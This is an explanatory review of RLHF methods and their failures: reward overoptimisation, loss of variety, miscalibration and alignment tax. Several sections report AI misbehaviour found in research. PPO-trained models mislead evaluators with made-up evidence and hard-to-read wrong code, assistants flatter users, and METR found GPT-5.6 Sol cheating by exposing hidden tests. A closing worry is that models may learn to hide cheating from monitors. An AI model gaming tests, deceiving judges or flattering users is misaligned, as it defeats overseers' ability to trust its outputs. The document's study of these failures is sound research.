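With unlimited data covering every possible output, DPO and PPO would have the same optimal policy. In practice, DPO learns from a fixed set of answers, while PPO keeps generating and scoring new answers from the current policy. Comparing them therefore shows how much the new answers help. In the *trlX* experiments on summaries, ILQL, another method that learned from fixed data, did slightly worse than PPO.

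*RS-DPO* (2024) combines the two approaches by sampling answers from the SFT model, using a reward model to pick pairs of better and worse ones, and training on the pairs with DPO. With Anthropic's preference data, PPO beat most of the alternatives tested, including fine-tuning on the best answers, but not RS-DPO. With the WebGPT data, PPO's average score on MT-Bench fell, mainly because of poor answers to follow-up requests. PPO's advantage therefore depended on the preference data. Singhal and colleagues had also found that the reward model for WebGPT learned little except length.

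### Credit for each ability

Learning from preferences produced better summaries than imitation did, even after adjusting for length and labeler time. PPO itself contributed less to the gain, since best-of-n gave similar quality at the same reward. Its advantage was that it reached that quality by generating one summary instead of several.

Reinforcement learning's contribution is harder to isolate for stories. Many of the early successes at making a story reach a chosen event came from restricting the model's choices or giving it hundreds of attempts. Alibaba's scene-writing model is stronger evidence for reinforcement learning, but its large lead over supervised fine-tuning (SFT) combines the effects of the reward and the algorithm.

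WebGPT's 58% win rate against a well-tuned SFT model may be a better guide to what PPO adds in instruction following than InstructGPT's 73%, though WebGPT covers only question answering. By 2023, pretrained models were strong enough that good examples or a prompt could produce much of the ordinary helpfulness that InstructGPT had needed human feedback to learn.

In maths, most of DeepMind's gain from reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning disappeared when a reward model helped choose among many solutions. The gain came from expert iteration, which repeatedly selects the model's best solutions and trains the model to imitate them, so it is evidence for that method but doesn't show that the model needed PPO.

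## Were the outputs better, or only more pleasing to the judge?

Training on a learned reward usually improves a model's outputs at first and then makes them worse, while the reward keeps rising. Human approval can be just as misleading. In a 2024 experiment, reinforcement learning hardly changed a model's accuracy on questions about a text, but people accepted 65% of its wrong answers afterwards, up from 41%. Using a program to check answers and rewarding the correct ones avoids these problems only if the check is hard to cheat. Fresh labels, larger reward models and better-trained labelers should all help, but researchers have measured only some of these effects.

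### When the reward rises and quality falls

Stiennon and colleagues tested how far they could optimize a policy for summarizing Reddit posts before its summaries got worse. They trained several policies against an early version of their reward model, varying the strength of the KL penalty so that some moved much further from the SFT model than others. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with the human-written references. The summaries improved when policies moved a little. As policies moved further, labelers liked the summaries less, although the reward model predicted that they would like them more, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' choices.

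This is overoptimisation, and it is a case of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target.

Tracing the curve in detail takes a great many human comparisons, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a model in place of human labelers. Their "gold" judge was InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, and they defined its scores as the true quality. It labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, always choosing the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and used them as the reward for best-of-n or PPO. They could then compare the smaller model's score, which was being optimized, with the gold score.

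Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The true score followed these formulas:

best-of-n: true score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: true score = d × (a − b × log d)

The numbers a and b depend on the method and the reward model, and a larger b means quality starts to fall sooner. The starting model scores 0 on average.

With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.25 for best-of-n, the curve's slope, a − 2bd, reaches zero at d = a/(2b) = 2. Because d is the square root of the KL, the KL at that point is 4, which the formula log n − (n − 1)/n gives when n is about 148.

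| Samples (n) | KL | d | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first 16 samples. With about 24 million samples, the outputs would be no better than the starting model's, yet the reward model's score would have risen throughout, roughly in line with d.

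For reinforcement learning, the true score peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). With a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, which are also invented values, the peak is at d = 4.5, or a KL of 20, where the true score is 0.90. Gao and colleagues found that PPO needs far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the outputs and to make them worse. The two methods look more alike when compared at the same reward-model score, though PPO reached a higher peak.

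Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from results with up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. That is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to data they already had.

One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers, according to a small reward model, was "A sponge". The best of 100 was a description of a tornado. The small model scored it 0.90, against 0.23 for the sponge, but the gold judge scored it −0.34, against 0.48 for the sponge. The best of 30,000 was a definition of a pothole, which the gold judge scored 0.55, slightly above the sponge. Most people would surely prefer the sponge, so the experiment shows how training on a copy of a judge goes wrong, but gives little evidence of how good the judge is.

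### Why quality turns down

Part of the gap between the reward and true quality is ordinary luck. Suppose that the reward equals the true quality plus a random error, both follow a bell curve, and the two are unrelated. An output with a very high reward then probably has high quality and a lucky error. The share of the apparent gain that is real is

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error).

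If quality and the judge's random error have equal variance, half the gain in the judge's score is a real gain in quality. Quality still rises with the score, so this kind of error can't make it fall.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to outputs that differ from those in the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model may keep rewarding longer outputs after the extra words stop helping.

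The KL penalty should prevent this, but in these experiments it worked no better than stopping training early. Policies at the same KL had the same true score, whatever the size of the penalty. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings.

Training without a separate reward model doesn't remove the problem either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences, such as DPO. It used GPT-4's choices as a proxy for true quality. Correcting the training for length didn't stop the decline in quality, and may have made it worse.

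### When people are the weak point

Training on human approval can favour outputs whose faults the judges miss. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested for this on two tasks with known answers, so they could compare what people approved with what was correct.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The evaluators, 35 experienced readers such as teachers and editors, could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, the model wrote programs for problems from APPS. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests.

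The models had 7 billion parameters and were trained with SFT and then PPO. The researchers tried two reward models for reading. One learned from people's judgments of arguments like these, and the other from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model. A pilot study showed that people usually tried two or three simple tests, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest of the problem's tests (34 on average). This reward matched the evaluators' verdicts almost as well as the evaluators matched one another (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

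| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Wrong verdicts by evaluators | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while the share of correct outputs hardly changed. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators' accuracy on the reading questions was worse than chance.

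The evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task before and after PPO, and spent slightly longer on the PPO model's programs (558 seconds against 540), so they weren't trying less hard. Between 71% and 90% of them made more mistakes after PPO, too many for the effect to be due to a few gullible people.

The reading model made up evidence before PPO too, but did so more convincingly afterwards. In one case it supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with detailed statistics, which the evaluator cited as the reason for agreeing. Its arguments also no longer contained contradictions. The programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied on their own tests, which wrong programs often passed. One wrong program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The SFT model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its code was clear enough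 for the evaluator to see the error.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with correctness as the reward. Those models did become more accurate, and the share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose much less. So the problem came largely from the imperfect reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

The results might not hold for judges with more time. A passage of 5,000 tokens takes about a quarter of an hour to read, so evaluators with three minutes had to trust the argument to some extent. Wen and colleagues reply that much of the feedback used to train and rank models comes from anonymous users who may spend only a minute on it. It is also unclear how much of the passage the reading model was given, and without the passage it could have improved little except its rhetoric. The paper's list of training inputs omits the passage, but some of the printed arguments quote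 from it.

### Confident answers and agreeable ones

Confident wording makes errors harder to notice. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told several models to answer either assertively or cautiously, and hid this instruction from the crowdworkers who judged the answers and looked for errors. The researchers also checked 300 examples carefully themselves. The crowdworkers missed more factual errors in the assertive answers. They also thought the cautious answers had more factual errors than ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer.

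More assertive answers received higher overall quality ratings (a correlation of 0.68). This doesn't show that people rewarded the tone, because better answers may also sound more confident. But in a separate test, factual errors affected overall ratings much less than refusals to answer did. A reward model trained on such ratings would therefore penalise factual errors only weakly.

Hosking and colleagues found only preliminary evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive. At the same rated quality, Meta's Llama 2 13B, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B, which was not. But the two models differ in many other ways, and two of the paper's three authors worked at Cohere.

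A model can also please a judge by agreeing with them, which researchers call sycophancy when the model gains approval at the expense of the truth. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. All five praised a poem or an argument more if the user claimed to like it. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest fall for Llama 2. When a user credited John Donne's "Song" to Sylvia Plath, an assistant that could identify the real author discussed it as Plath's.

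All five assistants had trained on human feedback, but that alone doesn't show that the feedback caused their sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues therefore examined 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness data used to train Anthropic's 2022 assistant. They used GPT-4 to describe how the two replies in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a statistical model to estimate how much each feature affected people's choices. Agreeing with the user's views was consistently among the strongest predictors of which reply people preferred. However, no single feature changed the probability that people would prefer a reply by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also favoured truthful replies.

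Training on such data should therefore push a model towards both agreement and truth. When the researchers used the reward model for Claude 2 to select outputs or train a model, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. Best-of-n gave more truthful answers when the researchers added a request for the truth to the conversation that the reward model scored, so the reward model could evidently favour truthful answers more than it normally did.

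Sycophancy has also affected a finished product. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, because it flattered users.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) narrows the case against preference data by taking into account whether the user was right. In three collections of human preferences, including Anthropic's, the preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but there were many ties, and agreement often affected people's choices most where it was appropriate. An assistant should agree with a user who is correct, so counting every agreeable reply as flattery overstates how much flattery people reward.

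### Do checked answers escape the problem?

Checking answers removes the need for a human judge or a learned reward model, but the policy can still exploit the check. A model can reach a correct final answer through faulty working, as the trace errors on GSM8K showed. In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, which also used a check as the reward, the model learned to write programs that passed two easy tests without solving the whole problem. Using all the tests as the reward largely fixed this fault.

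A capable model may find a way into the system that runs its tests, however thorough the tests are. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, encountered this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the test consists of over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

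METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol's early submissions contained code that exposed the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. The estimated time horizon depends enormously on how the cheating counts:

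| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. The highest figure is also far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tests.

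METR doesn't attribute the cheating to reinforcement learning in the post, and it notes that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats. But training that rewarded the same passing results would have reinforced the exploits along with the honest solutions. METR could tell the two apart only by looking at how the model had reached its results.

Penalising the cheating that people detect could also teach a model to hide its cheating. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly, because OpenAI's monitoring could catch the misconduct. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. Wen and colleagues' evaluators faced the same difficulty on a small scale, when the obvious errors disappeared and the subtle ones stayed.

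### What helps, and how much

Gao and colleagues used their formula to calculate the benefit of collecting fresh labels as the policy changes. If training covers a distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the final true score rises by

b × d × log k.

In the invented PPO example above, four stages would add 0.2 × 4.5 × 1.39, or about 1.2, to a score of 0.9. This assumes that a and b stay the same at each stage and that the distances add up, which Gao and colleagues didn't test. In practice, fresh labels mattered for OpenAI's first summarisers but made no difference when it trained models to write cheerful or vivid sentences. Fresh labels also can't correct faults in the labelers' own judgement.

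Larger reward models and more data both help. In Stiennon and colleagues' work, doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size by about 1.8. Gao and colleagues found that with larger reward models, scores peaked higher and then declined more gently. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than guessing.

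The returns from adding comparisons shrink quickly, however. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a gold judge with 70 billion parameters and trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. The highest true score that best-of-n reached with each reward model rose linearly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. By that formula, repeating the gain made between 600 and 300,000 comparisons would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. For the smallest reward model, a formula using plain log M fitted almost as well and would give 150 million instead. The study used no human judges and trained no policies, so these figures are only a rough guide to RLHF.

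In OpenAI's summary experiments, training the labelers brought their choices clearly closer to the researchers' own. Hosking and colleagues also suggest using trained and well-motivated judges, though they did not test the idea. Wen and colleagues' results show the limits of this approach. They trained their reading evaluators on practice questions, dropped 10 of the original 45, and paid twice as much for a correct verdict as for a wrong one, but the PPO model still misled the people who remained.

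A model could also help judges by criticising an answer, writing tests for a program, splitting a task into smaller parts or arguing the opposite case. Wen and colleagues point out that most research on such help has not tested it on subtle, misleading errors. They tested an automatic detector that uses a model's internal activity instead of its output. A similar detector had earlier identified faulty programs almost perfectly in a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them. Wen and colleagues' detector did little better than guessing on programs from their PPO model.

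## What did the models lose?

Models trained on human preferences lost some of their skill at standard tests and some of the variety in their writing, and their probabilities became a poorer guide to whether they were right. The losses on tests came largely from what the training left out, and OpenAI recovered most of them by mixing pretraining text back in. The other two losses follow partly from the training goal, because a model earns the most reward by always giving the highest-scoring output. Researchers have proposed many ways to restore variety and calibration, usually by changing the reward or adding a step when the model is in use.

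### Lower scores on standard tests

When OpenAI trained GPT-3 with PPO on its customers' requests, the model's scores fell on several public benchmarks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* calls this an alignment tax, a loss of ability that comes with training a model to do what people want.

Scores fell most notably on four tests. SQuAD contains questions about passages, including some that the passage doesn't answer. DROP's questions require counting or arithmetic as well as reading. In HellaSwag, the model has to choose the most sensible continuation of a text. The fourth test is translation from French to English. The table gives the scores of the 175-billion-parameter models with worked examples in the prompt.

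| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag (% correct) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

SFT alone lowered scores on three of the four tests, so PPO didn't cause all of the losses. (The model in the SFT column had gone through its examples 16 times, while the model PPO started from had gone through them twice, with some pretraining text mixed in.) But the score on RTE, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, rose from 61% for GPT-3 to 71% after PPO.

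The format of the answers may explain some of the loss. F1 scores an answer by the words it shares with the expected one, as ROUGE-1 does. If the expected answer is "25 to 44" and the model writes "People aged 25 to 44 were second", the answer is right but scores 0.6. A model that has learned to answer customers in sentences would lose points this way. Scores on HellaSwag, where the model only chooses among given endings, fell much less than scores on the tests with written answers. But PPO still lowered the SQuAD score by 18 points when the prompt included worked examples, which show the model which format to use, so format probably doesn't explain all of the loss.

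### Mixing pretraining back in

The last column of the table is the version that OpenAI released as InstructGPT. Its training, called PPO-ptx, maximises

average of [ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ) ] + γ × average of log π(z).

The first average is the usual penalised reward on customers' prompts. In the second, z is a passage from GPT-3's pretraining data, and log π(z) is the pretraining loss with its sign reversed. The objective therefore favours a policy whose outputs score well with the reward model and which still predicts ordinary text well. Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02 and γ to 27.8, and used eight passages of pretraining text for every output the policy generated. This doubled the training time but hardly changed how much labelers liked the answers.

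With examples in the prompt, the mixture made up all of the loss on SQuAD, about three quarters of it on DROP and translation, and more than all of it on HellaSwag. Without examples, it worked less well on DROP, where GPT-3 scored 27.5, the PPO model 13.1 and InstructGPT 15.2.

Ouyang and colleagues also tried a stronger KL penalty, which holds the policy near its starting point. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, they raised β to 2, a hundred times the normal value, but the scores on SQuAD and DROP never fully recovered and the reward fell sharply. This is probably because the KL penalty compares the policy with the old model only on answers to customers' prompts. Those prompts are far less varied than the pretraining text and rarely include French sentences or reading tests, so the policy can drift on these while staying close to the old model on the prompts.

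The losses therefore depended more on the training data than on reinforcement learning itself. Anthropic's larger models kept or improved most of their benchmark scores after preference training. But when OpenAI trained the small model for twice as long, its scores on DROP and SQuAD fell from above GPT-3's to slightly below, even with pretraining text included.

### Why maximising reward reduces variety

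Suppose that a model can open a story in a lighthouse, in a market or with gibberish. Readers like the first two equally, so each earns a reward of 1, and gibberish earns 0. The model keeps a score for each opening and converts the scores into probabilities. On average, plain reinforcement learning with no KL penalty changes each score in proportion to

probability × (reward − average reward).

If the starting probabilities are 30%, 10% and 60%, the average reward is 0.4. The lighthouse's score rises by 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 and the market's by 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. The lighthouse gains three times as much, only because the model samples it three times as often. Following the same rule further gives these probabilities:

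| | Lighthouse | Market | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| Partway | 79% | 10% | 11% |
| Later | 94% | 4.5% | 1.3% |

If training continues, the model eventually opens every story in a lighthouse. The reward does not penalize this, because a model that always opens in a lighthouse scores as well as one that alternates between openings.

A KL penalty keeps the lighthouse and the market at their original ratio of three to one only if their rewards are exactly equal. If the reward model scores the lighthouse half a point higher, perhaps for no good reason, and β is 0.05, a typical value, the formula for the best policy multiplies the lighthouse's odds by exp(0.5/0.05), or about 22,000. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the best policy under a KL penalty gives every output some probability as long as the starting model does, and concludes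 that the policy can't collapse. The mathematics is right, but the market, which started out three times rarer than the lighthouse, is now about 66,000 times rarer, so hardly any reader would ever see it.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also identifies the objective as the cause of mode collapse, the usual name for a model's narrowing to a few kinds of output. It argues that the KL penalty only pushes against the objective. The paper proposes dividing each reward by the probability of its outcome, so that rare successes count for more. Training then pushes the policy to produce outcomes in proportion to their rewards. In the example, that would mean the lighthouse half the time and the market the other half.

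### Better on new inputs, but less varied

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) measured what models gained and lost through preference training. It compared SFT, best-of-16 and PPO, all based on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, and used GPT-4 as the judge.

For summaries, they trained on OpenAI's Reddit data and tested on Reddit posts and news articles. Best-of-16 did best on both, followed by PPO and then SFT. For instruction following, they used models that another group had released, and PPO did best. PPO's advantage was clearest on requests with several steps that build on one another, which were unlike the training data. Its performance dropped much less on these than SFT's did.

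A check on 25 articles weakens the news result. GPT-4 preferred the PPO model's summaries to the references 24% of the time and the SFT model's 8% of the time, but people preferred each model's summaries to the references 30% of the time.

To measure variety, Kirk and colleagues had the SFT and PPO models write 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. They counted how many different word sequences appeared, used another model to estimate how similar the summaries were in meaning, and checked how often sentences from different summaries contradicted one another. The PPO model's summaries were much less varied in wording and meaning than the SFT model's, but contradicted one another about as often.

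They then took one summary from each post, to see whether PPO makes a model's summaries of different posts more alike. The PPO summaries were again less varied than the SFT model's, but only slightly. The best-of-16 summaries were at least as varied as the SFT model's in wording and meaning, even though the reward model used for PPO had chosen them. So PPO itself must have contributed to the loss of variety.

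Raising the KL penalty made the summaries of each post less varied, as well as worse. This contradicts the simple theory, in which a stronger penalty should keep the policy closer to the more varied SFT model. Kirk and colleagues don't explain the result. PPO may have stopped well short of the best policy that the formula describes, in which case the formula would be a poor guide to short training runs.

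These experiments found evidence of lost variety only in summaries, where users have little need of it. Early tests on instruction following found no meaningful difference in variety, perhaps because the measures suit short texts. In maths, variety helps a model find an answer over many attempts, and the same narrowing appears as a lower pass@k (the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts) when k is large.

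### Galaxy, quasar, xylophone

More recent work looks at creative tasks, where sameness does more harm. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) gave six models from the Llama, Phi and Qwen families a test in which they had to list words as unrelated as possible. On average, a model's ten most frequent words made up 25.5% of its output. "Galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were among the 30 most common words in all three families. People would presumably repeat words too. This result also has no comparison with the models before post-training, so it doesn't show what caused the repetition.

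*Narrative Flattening* (2026) finds that post-training narrows the themes, emotions and style of models' fiction. It cites West and Potts (2025), who found that pretrained models beat their post-trained versions at tasks that call for unpredictable output, including creative writing. It also cites two studies that trace the problem to the preference data. One argues that annotators systematically prefer familiar text. The other finds that the names, settings and jobs that recur in models' stories come from preference data rather than pretraining. A reward model trained on such preferences would score familiar stories higher, even if the reinforcement learning algorithm did not itself reduce variety.

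Other training stages besides reinforcement learning also reduce variety. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* distinguishes variety in a model's next-token predictions from variety in its finished outputs, and finds that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that one group found the steepest drop at the DPO stage, and another found that the chat template, the fixed layout that marks out each turn of a conversation, reduces variety by itself. People who write or brainstorm with these models also produce less varied text and ideas.

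A good objection to most of these measurements is that gibberish would also score as varied. Suppose one model writes 16 different stories, of which three are worth reading, while another writes 12 good stories that amount to six distinct ones. The first model's output is more varied, but the second gives the reader twice as many distinct good stories. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* cites a 2025 finding that models trained on preferences keep more variety among their high-quality outputs. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) adds that models don't always write stereotyped text, and tests a wide range of poetic forms and topics to find out when they do.

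### Getting variety back

Raising the sampling temperature, a setting that evens out the model's probabilities, is a poor remedy because it makes bad outputs more likely along with neglected good ones. In the last row of the story example, a temperature of 2 replaces each probability with its square root and rescales. The market rises from 4.5% to 16%, but gibberish also rises, from 1.3% to 9%. Verine and colleagues (2025), cited in the same review, found that raising the temperature can't recover the variety that training removes.

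Changing the prompt can produce more varied responses. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes verbalized sampling, which asks the model for several plausible responses and how likely each one is. For example, a model that always sets the opening in a lighthouse when asked for one story has to produce other openings when asked for five.

Other methods change the training. The same survey describes DivPO, which selects good but rare responses as the preferred examples, and CRPO, which rewards novelty and surprise alongside usefulness. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) mentions rewards for whole sets of outputs. These address the cause of the problem, because a second copy of a story gets as much reward as a different story when each output is scored alone, but can get none when the set is scored together.

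*CreativityNeuro* instead adjusts the weights of a finished model. On an association test, this cut the share of the ten most common words by 10.2 percentage points, from about 25% of the output to about 15%. The entropy of the vocabulary rose by 0.59 on a logarithmic scale, roughly equivalent to using 1.8 times as many words. A wider choice of words on this test does not show that the model would write more original stories.

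### Probabilities that stop matching the facts

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.8 should be correct. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by each group's share of the answers. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence, of which 70% are right, and 40 answers with 60% confidence, of which 55% are right. The gaps are 0.20 and 0.05, so the error is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14.

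Pretraining encourages good calibration, but a reward for right answers doesn't. If answer A is right 70% of the time on some kind of question and B 30%, and the model can't tell which is right in a given case, good calibration means giving A a probability of 70% and B 30%.

| Probability given to A | Average pretraining loss | Average reward (1 if right) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.68 |
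| 1.00 | infinite | 0.70 |

The loss is lowest when the model's probability equals the true frequency, but the reward is highest when the model always answers A, as if it were certain.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) has the best-known measurement, a pair of plots comparing GPT-4's probabilities with its accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The two matched closely before post-training, which included PPO, and much less closely afterwards.

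InstructGPT's results suggest that SFT can have a similar effect on confidence. Ouyang and colleagues compared the probabilities that models gave to pairs of sentences such as "The mechanic called to inform the customer that he had completed the repair" and the same sentence with "she". Neither version is more correct, so strong confidence in one is unjustified. GPT-3's average uncertainty was about that of a 79–21 split, compared with 89–11 for the SFT model and 85–15 for the PPO model. InstructGPT returned to 79–21, so mixing in pretraining text seems to have undone this change as well.

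Post-training doesn't always leave a model badly calibrated. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that, on practice questions for the American medical licensing exam, GPT-4 was right 93% of the time when it gave its answers an average probability of 0.96. GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time. Because these are two different models, the comparison is weak evidence about the effects of post-training. GPT-4's high probabilities may be more accurate simply because it is a stronger model.

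Calibration is harder in maths. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports calibration errors above 0.3 for every base model it tested on maths problems, mostly from overconfidence. Training on verifiable rewards made the models more confident and their overconfidence worse, so even a perfectly accurate answer key doesn't protect calibration.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Some of the overconfidence comes from how developers score answers. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so even a model that is only 10% sure improves its expected score by guessing. If a wrong answer lost c points and a right one earned 1, guessing would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right was above c/(1 + c), which is 75% when c is 3. The paper also reports that models are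 more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it. Penalizing wrong answers might not fix this.

*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests adding a penalty to the reward equal to the distance between the model's confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. As printed, this would encourage overconfidence. A model that is right 70% of the time pays an average penalty of 0.42 if its confidence is 0.7, but only 0.30 if its confidence is 1. Squaring the distance fixes this, because the average penalties become 0.21 and 0.30, so the accurate confidence gets the lower penalty. Both versions require knowing the right answer, as the paper notes about its own version, and open-ended requests often don't have one.

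So calibration is lost because the reward counts only right answers. Reinforcement learning will train well-calibrated confidence if the reward also scores confidence. Another option is to leave the trained model unchanged and correct its confidence afterwards. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) does this using the original pretrained model. It warns that better calibration may lead users to trust answers that are still wrong. Even with perfect calibration, one in ten of the answers given with 90% confidence will be false.
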